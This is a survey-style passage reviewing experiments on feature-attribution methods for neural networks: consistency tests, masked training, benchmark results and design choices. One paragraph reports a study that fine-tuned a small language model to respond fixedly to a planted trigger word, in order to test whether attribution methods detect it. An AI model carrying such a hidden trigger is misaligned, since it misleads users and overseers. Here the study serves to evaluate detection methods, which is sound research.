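Here $z$ is the image with any subset of its pixels missing, and $z \setminus k$ is the same image with pixel $k$ missing too. The published formula uses a different letter for the pixel in the terms for $f$, which looks like a misprint.

Terejanu and colleagues report checking 3,104,640 conditions. That is exactly 539 images × 64 pixels × 90 ordered pairs of different digits, and 539 is 30% of the 1,797 images in scikit-learn's *load_digits* version of the dataset. The test therefore counted one condition for each combination of image, pixel and digit pair. Each condition covers $2^{63}$ coalitions, and the paper does not specify which of them they evaluated.

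The table shows the percentage of conditions that held, with the standard deviation over five training runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data. In masked training, each pixel of a training image is missing with probability 0.5.

| Training | Epochs | Summary of each feature | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | Outflow and inflow | 92.7% ± 0.8 | 65.7% ± 2.6 |
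| Ordinary | 100 | Outflow | 94.3% ± 1.7 | 86.0% ± 1.8 |
| Masked | 100 | Outflow | 92.7% ± 0.6 | 91.1% ± 1.1 |
| Masked | 500 | Outflow | 93.1% ± 1.1 | 96.1% ± 1.0 |
| Masked | 1,000 | Outflow | 94.4% ± 1.0 | 96.4% ± 0.9 |

The choice of summary made the largest difference. Leaving out the inflow raised the pass rate by 20 points and also ensures missingness. Masked training added 5 points at 100 epochs, and longer masked training added another 5. Terejanu and colleagues do not report ordinary training beyond 100 epochs, so the table does not show whether longer training would have helped without masking.

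They also say the pass rate converges towards full consistency with more epochs. However, going from 500 to 1,000 epochs raised it by only 0.3 percentage points, less than the variation between runs. At a pass rate of 96.4%, about 112,000 conditions still failed.

### Do better explanations go with better accuracy?

Terejanu and colleagues conclude that better explainability yields better accuracy. Accuracy and consistency rise together in the three masked runs, but so does the number of epochs, which could improve each separately. Ordinary training with outflow is a counterexample, because it was about as accurate as the longest masked training (94.3% and 94.4%) but its pass rate was 10 points lower.

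Across the four versions that use only outflow, accuracy and consistency have a slightly negative correlation (−0.16), but four points cannot establish a trend in either direction. The best and worst versions also differ in accuracy by only about nine of the 539 test images. The evidence supports the weaker claim that masked training raised the pass rate without a lasting loss of accuracy.

### What a pass rate can show

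The test is narrower than the axiom because both scores come from the same network. Let $g = f' - f$ be the lead of the digit 9 over the digit 5. Under the condition, a pixel that never reduces this lead, whatever other pixels are present, must not get a negative share of it. This checks signs within one network. People who retrain a model need to compare two separately trained networks, and they cannot predict the result of that comparison from a high pass rate on digit scores. Terejanu and colleagues could have compared their five runs of each version, but used them only to average the pass rates.

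The paper also lacks a baseline pass rate for random attributions. Suppose the test used one coalition for each condition. If a pixel contributes more to the score for 9 than to the score for 5, the inequality holds with the digits in one order and fails in the other. If conditions where the inequality fails count as passes, half of all conditions pass automatically, and random attributions would score 75%. If a pass instead means that the attributions are in the same order as the contributions, random attributions would score 50%. The 65.7% in the first row is worse than chance under the first method of counting and better under the second.

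Another difficulty is that a network can pass by avoiding interactions. When pixel $k$ goes missing from the full image, the prediction changes by

$$f(x) - f(x \setminus k) = \rho_k(x) + \sum_{l \ne k} \bigl[\rho_l(x) - \rho_l(x \setminus k)\bigr].$$

The sum is the total change in the other pixels' attributions when pixel $k$ is removed. In an additive network it is zero, so the attribution equals the contribution and every check passes. A higher pass rate could therefore mean that the network divides interactions more fairly or that it has fewer interactions to divide. Terejanu and colleagues did not measure how strongly the pixels interact.

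Sampling coalitions cannot prove that the axiom's condition holds, because a single coalition that reverses the inequality makes the axiom inapplicable. If 1,000 random coalitions all satisfy the inequality, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all coalitions violate it, but 0.3% of $2^{63}$ is about 28 million billion coalitions. A failure counted in such a test therefore does not prove that the axiom was violated.

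VeriSHAP makes a stronger test possible for small networks because it can bound a pixel's marginal contributions to $g$ over every coalition. If the lower bound were at least zero, the axiom's condition would hold, and a negative attribution would be a proven violation.

### Why masked training might help

The test depends on the network's outputs for images with missing pixels, which can be erratic because ordinary training includes no such images. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem with a network whose weights they set by hand to count the pixels of certain colors in an image. They then altered it to respond unpredictably to any color outside its fixed list, as a trained network might to unfamiliar inputs.

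Three common tests rank attribution methods by changing pixels and measuring how the output changes. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the ranking based on the known correct answer.

| Test | Predictable network | Unpredictable on unfamiliar colors |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (adding pixels in order of attribution) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (removing them in that order) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
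| Sensitivity-N (comparing output changes with summed attributions) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Masked training makes inputs with missing pixels familiar to the network. It also discourages the network from relying on combinations of pixels, because any given pair appears together in only a quarter of the training examples. Weaker interactions between pixels would raise the pass rate for the reason given above. Both explanations are plausible, but the digit experiment does not distinguish between them.

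The masking rate also matters, and Terejanu and colleagues tested only 0.5. With 64 pixels, this rate leaves between 24 and 40 pixels present in about 97% of training images, and the network almost never trains on a complete image. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so coalitions of 24 to 40 pixels carry only about a quarter of the overall weight.

Masked training alone does not determine how a network divides a prediction among the features. It compares the correct label with the network's output on each masked input, which is the sum of the attributions recomputed for that input. The two networks that compute $\min(x_1,x_2)$ have the same output on every masked input, so they have the same masked training loss, although one gives all the credit to feature 1 and the other to feature 2. ViaSHAP's extra loss does distinguish giving all the credit to one feature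 from splitting it equally.

In *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, Alkhatib, Ennadir and colleagues (2023) report that the built-in attributions of a similar network, IGNNet, align with the true Shapley values without such a loss. IGNNet connects features by their correlations in the data instead of by learned distances, which fixes in advance part of the structure that TableGraphNet learns. The reported alignment is again evidence of closeness to the Shapley values, not a test of the axiom.

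### Making an object more important on purpose

Another kind of experiment changes what a network has to learn, so that the experimenters know which of two networks relies more on a feature. Yang and Kim (2019) did this with the BAM benchmark, introduced in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They made 100,000 images by pasting objects from 10 classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from 10 classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

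They then checked that the two networks use different parts of the image:

| Network | Complete image | Object removed | Scene replaced with gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on objects | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Trained on scenes | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Guessing would give 10%. The object's pixels should therefore get more attribution in the first network than in the second. Yang and Kim measure the gap with the model contrast score:

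$$\text{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}}).$$

$G$ is the average attribution of the object's pixels over correctly classified images, after rescaling each attribution map to run from 0 to 1.

TCAV, which scores a whole concept such as "dog" instead of single pixels, had the highest contrast score. GradCAM, which computes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, was close behind, followed by SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back to the pixels, changed little between networks and kept highlighting the edges of the object.

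Yang and Kim also trained ten scene classifiers, varying the number of scene classes whose images all contained a dog from one to ten. The more classes have a dog, the less it reveals about the scene. Removing the dog from bamboo forest images lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points when one to six classes had dogs, but by at most 2 points when seven or more did. The scores from TCAV and GradCAM followed this drop most closely, while those from the other methods changed much less. Because the dog's importance fell in one step instead of gradually, the result shows that these two methods can detect a large change, but is weaker evidence that they can detect small ones.

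BAM resembles a consistency test but does not meet the axiom's condition, which covers every coalition for a single input. BAM tests only one coalition, by removing the whole object, and reports accuracy averaged over many images. It also rescales attributions by dividing them by the largest one. If the object's attribution rises from 2 to 4 while the largest attribution elsewhere rises from 2 to 8, the object's rescaled value falls from 1 to 0.5. A consistent rule can therefore get a poor contrast score.

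The ranking also depends on the measure. Yang and Kim's other two scores measure whether a method gives an unimportant object less attribution than the part of the scene it covers, and whether attributions stay similar when an added object does not change the output. The plain gradient did well on both but had a low contrast score.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a stricter test, showing identical test images to networks trained differently. They trained classifiers on photographs of cats and dogs in three settings. In the first, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, on none. The networks from the first setting did rely on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where it was equally common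 on both animals.

The attributions hardly reflected this. Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. When the watermark was present, its area received about twice the average attribution per pixel in all three settings. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether it had been informative or equally common in both classes during training explained only 2% to 3%, although the small difference was in the expected direction. The watermark received the largest share of attribution in networks trained without it.

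Inverting the color code, so that dark pixels have high values, left the pictures unchanged but reversed the watermark effect for some methods. This is likely because these methods multiply by the pixel's distance from a baseline near zero, and the inversion moves bright pixels towards that baseline.

These results do not prove violations of the axiom. Clark and colleagues also measured shares, and they used absolute values, which hide whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. A network from the balanced setting may also need the watermarked pixels to correct for the watermark. Still, someone who used these methods to find out which network relied on the watermark would learn very little. GradCAM and TCAV, which did best in BAM, were not among the five methods tested.

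Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, found a much larger effect of training. They placed shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds and trained networks on balanced data, where the background doesn't help identify the object, or on imbalanced data, where it does. The table shows the share of attribution that fell on the foreground object, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Convolutional network, balanced | Convolutional network, imbalanced | Vision transformer, balanced | Vision transformer, imbalanced |
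|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 94% | 52% | 71% | 58% |
| Gradient times input | 96% | 50% | 71% | 58% |
| Integrated Gradients | 95% | 53% | 68% | 49% |

The methods responded strongly to training here, perhaps because the background covers most of the image and the watermark only a small part. The comparison is less controlled than Clark and colleagues', since the attributions for each network were computed on images from its own dataset. The share for the convolutional networks on imbalanced data also had standard deviations above 20 points between runs.

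Language models allow a similar experiment with words. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues in which researchers plant words known to predict the label, confirm that the trained classifier uses them, and check whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. In the version that responded most reliably, the trigger received all of the attribution under occlusion, 67% under Shapley value sampling, 37% under LIME, 14% under KernelSHAP and 4% under Integrated Gradients. In a less reliable version, no method gave the trigger more than 8%.

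KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, so much of the gap between them probably comes from estimation error. Lee and colleagues found the same gap in hand-set networks in which some features cancel others, with a mean squared error of 0.055 for Shapley value sampling and 0.470 for KernelSHAP.

### Networks with hand-set weights

Changing the training data does not guarantee what a network learns. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images in which objects at the center and at the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. Anyone who assumed it used both would have wrongly faulted an attribution method for ignoring the center.

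Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of their networks by hand. The main network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and identifies the most common color among the patches in an image. Every pixel in a patch counts equally, for or against each answer, so the correct attribution is known. They score each method by the overlap between its attributions and the correct pixels, using an $F_1$ score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). A method fails if its score is below 0.5.

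| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Ignoring the signs of attributions | Pass |
| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative attributions alone | Fail |
| LIME | Image regions from SAM, a segmentation network | Pass |
| LIME | Regions from the Quickshift algorithm | Pass, but fails at 0.6 |
| LIME | Regions from the Felzenszwalb algorithm | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | True background color as baseline | Pass |
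| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | Black as baseline | Fail |
| GradCAM, IBA, ExPerturb | Positive attributions alone | Pass |

IBA limits the information that passes through a layer, and ExPerturb searches for a mask that preserves the output. Like GradCAM, both show only positive contributions.

The true background was a very dark gray, and whether two methods passed depended on using that gray or black as the baseline. Occlusion is consistent for every network, yet it failed with a black baseline, so a consistent method can still give wrong answers when the baseline is wrong. DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often gave opposite signs to neighboring pixels of similar color, which matters for consistency because the axiom compares signed values.

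Even when a test has a known correct answer, that answer depends on how importance is defined. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines a feature's true importance as the change in output after an intervention on that feature. For tabular data, the intervention lowers the feature by one hundredth of its range. The plain gradient scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to the true importances, compared with 0.64 for Integrated Gradients and 0.60 for KernelSHAP. The gradient's high score is unsurprising, because a gradient also measures the effect of a very small change.

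One study on images removed whole parts of a drawn bird, such as its wings, and included images with missing parts in the training data. No method scored above 0.38 on similarity. Training on images with missing parts is therefore not enough to make post-hoc attributions match the effect of removing a part.

Zhang and colleagues and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues examine one network at a time, but the consistency axiom compares two. With hand-set weights, a second network would be easy to build. In the color-counting network, the score for red is the number of red pixels. If a copy counts each red pixel twice, the marginal contribution of every red pixel to that score rises from 1 to 2 in every coalition. This satisfies the axiom's condition, so there is no need to check individual coalitions, and any method that gives a red pixel a lower attribution in the copy violates consistency.

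## Experiments that vary network design and training

Most experiments on how a network's design affects its attributions use a weaker test than the consistency axiom. Researchers remove features from an input to one network and check whether the features with the largest attributions change the output most. The axiom compares one feature's attribution in two networks, so a good ranking of features within each network does not guarantee that the attribution moves in the right direction between them.

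A common test on text removes the top-ranked words one after another and measures how the model responds. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) warns against calling one model more interpretable than another because it scores higher on this test. The shortened texts differ from anything in the training data, and models can react to them differently.

### The single-deletion score

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, designed a score that allows comparisons between image classifiers. It works as follows:

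1. Divide each image into 16 equal patches. Fine-tune the network for 30 epochs on ImageNet photographs, and blank out one random patch in half of them.
2. Take a test image, blank out each patch in turn, and record how far the logit of the correct class falls. The logit is the class score before the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities.
3. Add up the attributions of the pixels in each patch.
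4. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums, and average it over all test images.

The fine-tuning trains the network on images with a missing patch, so a drop in the logit reflects the lost content rather than the effect of an unfamiliar blank square. Accuracy on complete images hardly changes (76.1% before and 76.9% after for ResNet-50), but accuracy with the most damaging patch missing rises from 41.9% to 54.0%.

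The drop in step 2 is the patch's occlusion value, meaning its marginal contribution to the coalition of all other patches. The score doesn't depend on any other coalition, so it can penalize a consistent method. For example, the function $10\max(x_1,x_2) + x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with baseline zero has Shapley values 5, 5 and 1. Removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone changes nothing, and removing $x_3$ lowers the output by 1. The rank correlation between the Shapley values and these drops is −1, the worst possible score, even though the Shapley value is consistent for every network.

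### Scores for 23 attribution methods

Hesse and colleagues tested 19 attribution methods on ResNet-50, and for five of the gradient methods they also tested the absolute values of the attributions. In addition, they tested two methods made for vision transformers and two networks with built-in attributions.

| Method | With signs | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.255 | 0.125 |
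| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.111 |
| Gradient times input | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.073 |
| Gradient times input with SmoothGrad | −0.005 | 0.065 |

GradCAM and a close variant, XGrad-CAM, both scored 0.236. Two other GradCAM variants scored 0.213 and 0.192. RISE, which averages the network's output over many randomly masked images, scored 0.131, the plain gradient scored 0.127, and the remaining three methods scored 0.102 or less.

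All of these scores are low. Dropping the signs roughly halved the scores of the two best gradient methods, so the signs are informative for those methods.

The attribution method mattered less in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), which tests six versions of a network that plans delivery routes. Changing the stop with the largest attribution altered the network's decision in about half of the steps, and the averages for gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were within 0.02 of each other. However, the three methods highlighted different groups of features.

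### Networks with built-in attributions

The two networks with built-in attributions did better than every attribution method applied to the ordinary ResNet-50. BagNet-33 scored 0.797 and a B-cos version of ResNet-50 scored 0.314.

BagNet-33 scores each 33-pixel-wide window of the image separately and averages the results. A patch's contribution is therefore mostly independent of the rest of the image, and blanking the patch removes roughly the amount attributed to it. BagNet-33 is close to an additive model over patches, and the built-in attributions of additive models are provably consistent. Restricting the network to small windows lowers accuracy to 68.4%, compared with 76.9% for ResNet-50.

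A B-cos network multiplies each unit's weighted sum by a power of the cosine between the unit's inputs and its weights, so a unit responds strongly only when its inputs and weights point in similar directions. For a given image, the network acts as a weighted sum of the pixels, and each pixel's term in that sum is its attribution. The network's accuracy was 75.8%, about one point below ResNet-50's.

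B-cos attributions add up to the output, but they are not consistent in general. Take a single unit with two inputs that multiplies its weighted sum by the cosine itself, at $(1,1)$ with baseline zero:

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (1, 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ joins the empty coalition | 0.7071 | 0.7619 |
| $x_1$ joins {2} | 1.2929 | 1.2934 |
| Built-in attribution of $x_1$ | 1.0000 | 0.9967 |

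Both marginal contributions of $x_1$ rise, but its attribution falls. Although the violation is tiny, it means the axiom cannot be proved for all weights. A higher deletion score therefore does not guarantee that the axiom holds.

### Depth, width, bias terms and normalization

Hesse and colleagues then varied the network's design. They plot the results and emphasize the direction of each change instead of its exact size. The table gives the direction for most attribution methods, along with accuracy after fine-tuning.

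| Change | Deletion score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers | Falls with depth | 70.6%, 76.9%, 77.9%, 78.8% |
| Wider layers in ResNet-50 | Falls | 76.9% to 78.5% |
| No batch normalization in ResNet-50 | Rises | 76.9% to 75.1% |
| No batch normalization or bias terms | Rises further | 76.9% to 73.3% |
| VGG-16 instead of ResNet-50 | Rises | 76.9% to 72.1% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) instead of ResNet-50 | Falls | 76.9% to 82.7% |
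| Attributions for the probability, not the logit | Falls | Unchanged |

Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network during training. Hesse and colleagues repeated the tests of depth, normalization, bias terms and softmax on VGG networks and found effects in the same directions.

Removing bias terms helps because, in a network of rectified linear units without them, gradient times input equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, so the attributions add up to the output. Integrated Gradients is still inconsistent in such networks, as the earlier example with minimum functions showed. Hesse and colleagues offer no firm explanation for the effect of batch normalization, which might come from the constants it adds or from the normalization itself.

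Hesse and colleagues define the drops in terms of the logit, so the test compares attributions for the softmax probability with changes in a different quantity. Part of the lower softmax score may come from this mismatch.

Hesse and colleagues plotted each network's best deletion score against its accuracy and found that more accurate networks tended to score lower. For the same gain in accuracy, adding depth lowered the score more than adding width did.

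### Changing only the classification head

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, isolated the effect of the training loss. They froze pretrained image networks and trained only a new final layer, the classification head, to recognize the ImageNet classes. They trained one head with cross-entropy, which scores the softmax probabilities of all classes together, and another with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

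The frozen networks were ResNet-50s and vision transformers. Some were pretrained with labels, some with self-supervised methods such as DINO, which learn from unlabeled images, and some with CLIP, which learns from images and captions. The attribution methods included layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients, LIME, GradCAM and B-cos.

Their main measure uses a grid of images from different classes. It is the share of positive attribution for one class's score that falls on the image of that class, computed without removing any features. The table gives this share for layer-wise relevance propagation on ResNet-50.

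| Pretraining | Ordinary loss | Binary loss | Accuracy, ordinary loss | Accuracy, binary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 9% | 32% | 75.5% | 75.6% |
| MoCo v2 (self-supervised) | 50% | 80% | 67.5% | 66.9% |
| BYOL (self-supervised) | 48% | 66% | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| DINO (self-supervised) | 52% | 92% | 71.2% | 70.6% |

With CLIP pretraining, the share rose from 19% to 51%. On vision transformers, one attribution method gained 4 to 16 points, and two others gained at most about 5. GradCAM and gradient times input did not improve consistently on ordinary self-supervised networks.

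The evidence from removing pixels is weaker. Gairola and colleagues deleted the least important pixels first and measured how stable the prediction was. For ordinary networks, the binary loss helped consistently only with layer-wise relevance propagation and gave mixed results with other methods. The large gains are therefore in where the attribution falls, and only some of them carry over to pixel removal.

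Gairola and colleagues trace the difference to a property of softmax. Adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount differs from image to image. Ordinary cross-entropy is therefore the same for heads that differ only by such a shift. To demonstrate this, they built two heads that always give the same probabilities. With the same attribution method, the share was 65.7% for one head and 11.9% for the other.

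Suppose a network has two classes. Head 1 gives them the logits $x_1$ and $0$, and head 2 gives them $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_2$. Both heads produce the same probabilities for every input. At $(1,1)$ with baseline zero, the Shapley values for the first class's logit are $(1,0)$ under head 1 and $(1,1)$ under head 2. This change satisfies the axiom, because the marginal contributions of $x_2$ to that logit also rose. But someone who retrains the head could see the attribution to $x_2$ rise to equal that of $x_1$ even though no prediction has changed.

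With binary cross-entropy, each logit is the log-odds of its class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so two heads with the same probabilities have the same logits. A consistent rule must give them the same attributions. For Shapley values, subtracting the average logit over all classes achieves this for an ordinary head without retraining. In the example, the first class's adjusted logit is $x_1/2$ under both heads, so the attributions are $(1/2, 0)$ for both.

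### Training language models on missing words

A natural way to remove a word from text is to replace it with a mask token, a placeholder, but ordinary fine-tuning does not prepare a model for masked input. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) instead fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words, on batches in which half the texts were complete and the other half had a random share of their tokens masked, from none to all. Accuracy on complete text did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test generally found masked inputs to be similar to those the model was trained on.

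They then masked the tokens with the largest attributions step by step, recomputed the attributions each time, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from masking random tokens. A score of 0 means the method did no better than random masking. A signed method can exceed 100% by masking the tokens that support the correct answer, which pushes the model towards the wrong one.

| Method | Film reviews (SST2) | Story questions (bAbI-2) |
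|---|---|---|
| Search for the most damaging order | 187% | 139% |
| Occlusion, with signs | 171% | 136% |
| Integrated Gradients, with signs | 106% | 136% |
| Plain gradient | 40% | 96% |
| Gradient times input, with signs | −12% | 66% |

Masked fine-tuning changes the value function, because the model learns to make predictions for masked texts. It does not affect the consistency of occlusion, which holds however a network was trained. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar acknowledge that they could not measure how much their training improved the attributions, since the test is not valid on an ordinarily fine-tuned model.

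Attribution methods also do less well on general-purpose models. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a second model to rewrite a text, starting with the tokens that have the largest attributions, and measures how much must be rewritten before the prediction changes. On a news classification task, no method consistently beat choosing tokens at random when the model had not been fine-tuned for the task. Masking or deleting tokens instead of rewriting them made the results differ sharply between the fine-tuned and general-purpose models.

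In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extended masked training from fine-tuning to pretraining. They argue that standard training guarantees nothing about input attributions because it rewards only correct predictions. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it predicts the effect of removing a word only if the model is nearly linear between the original and altered inputs, which standard training does not require. Methods that replace words measure the effect directly, but the altered input may be unlike anything the model has seen. Two equally accurate models can also rely on different features.

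They therefore require two properties. Agreement means that an attribution predicts the effect of an intervention, such as masking a token, within a set tolerance. Validity means that training included such interventions. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens to fill in masked tokens in blocks of 64. Through this training, the mask token comes to represent "no information here", so masking a single token meets the validity condition.

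The model does not, however, compute an input attribution as part of its prediction. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues define a token's attribution as the drop in the logit when a mask replaces it. This is occlusion, which is consistent. In practice they use Integrated Gradients from the mask token to the actual token, which is not consistent. They say the path between the two runs through states the model trained on, but training contains only whole tokens and masks, not blends of them, so validity at the two ends does not extend to the gradients in between.

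The built-in attribution applies to concepts instead. Before predicting a token, the model rewrites its internal state as a sum of three parts: more than 33,000 labeled concepts, three times as many unlabeled ones, and a remainder. The logit is a linear function of this sum, so each concept's contribution to it can be computed exactly. With the concepts' activations as the features and zero as their baseline, the final step is an additive model, so its attributions are consistent. This result does not cover attributions to the tokens from which the model computed the concepts.

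Their four interpretability measures all concern this concept layer. They cover how well the model detects labeled concepts, how much labeled and unlabeled concepts overlap, what share of the logit's magnitude passes through concepts, and whether each concept favors related words. None compares a token's attribution with the effect of masking that token. In the base model, 87.6% of the logit's magnitude passed through concepts, including unlabeled ones.

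Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times more computation. But too much masking lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After a short continuation of training, it scored 28.0% with a schedule centered on 80% masking and 41.6% with masking rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

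### Sorting the design choices

Calculations, not only experiments, connect the design choices in the table to the consistency axiom or to what it compares.

| Choice | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Limiting interactions between features | Marginal contributions depend less on the coalition, and in an additive model all of them are equal |
| Dividing interactions by a fixed formula | The built-in attributions are exact Shapley values for any weights |
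| Adding a Shapley loss, as in ViaSHAP | The best possible division of a prediction is its Shapley value, but training may not reach it |
| Binary instead of ordinary cross-entropy | Equal predictions imply equal logits |
| Explaining the logit or the probability | The marginal contributions differ, so the axiom gives separate verdicts |
| Training on masked inputs | The outputs for incomplete inputs become learned predictions, but their division among features stays open |

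Other design choices have a measured effect but no known link to the consistency axiom. These are depth, width, batch normalization, the network family, the B-cos design, the explanation penalties in ShapNets, the removal of ViaSHAP's link function, and TableGraphNet's choice of summary, which also determines whether missingness holds. Removing bias terms is in this group too, because its mechanism concerns only the sum of the attributions. These results can help a designer choose among networks, but they probably depend on the data and the score.

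Results differ on whether masked training helps and by how much. In TableGraphNet, it raised the pass rate on the consistency test. Hesse and colleagues computed their deletion score on the same ResNet-50 with and without fine-tuning on images with blanked patches, and the score was lower after fine-tuning for 17 of the 19 methods. GradCAM fell from 0.342 to 0.236, while Integrated Gradients with a random baseline fell only from 0.261 to 0.255 and then had the highest score. The attributions may not have become worse, because fine-tuning also changed the drops that serve as the reference. But the higher scores before fine-tuning partly measured how the network reacts to unfamiliar images.

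It is also unsettled whether accuracy trades off against attribution quality. Hesse and colleagues found a trade-off when comparing whole networks, but Gairola and colleagues found that a more powerful head could improve both. On an ordinary ResNet-50 with DINO pretraining, replacing the single-layer head with three B-cos layers raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1% and the share of Integrated Gradients attribution on the correct image from 70% to 89%. Three ordinary layers also raised accuracy, but often lowered that share. Both studies could be right, because they use different measures. A larger network may be harder to explain by deletion even if a better head concentrates its attributions on the right object.
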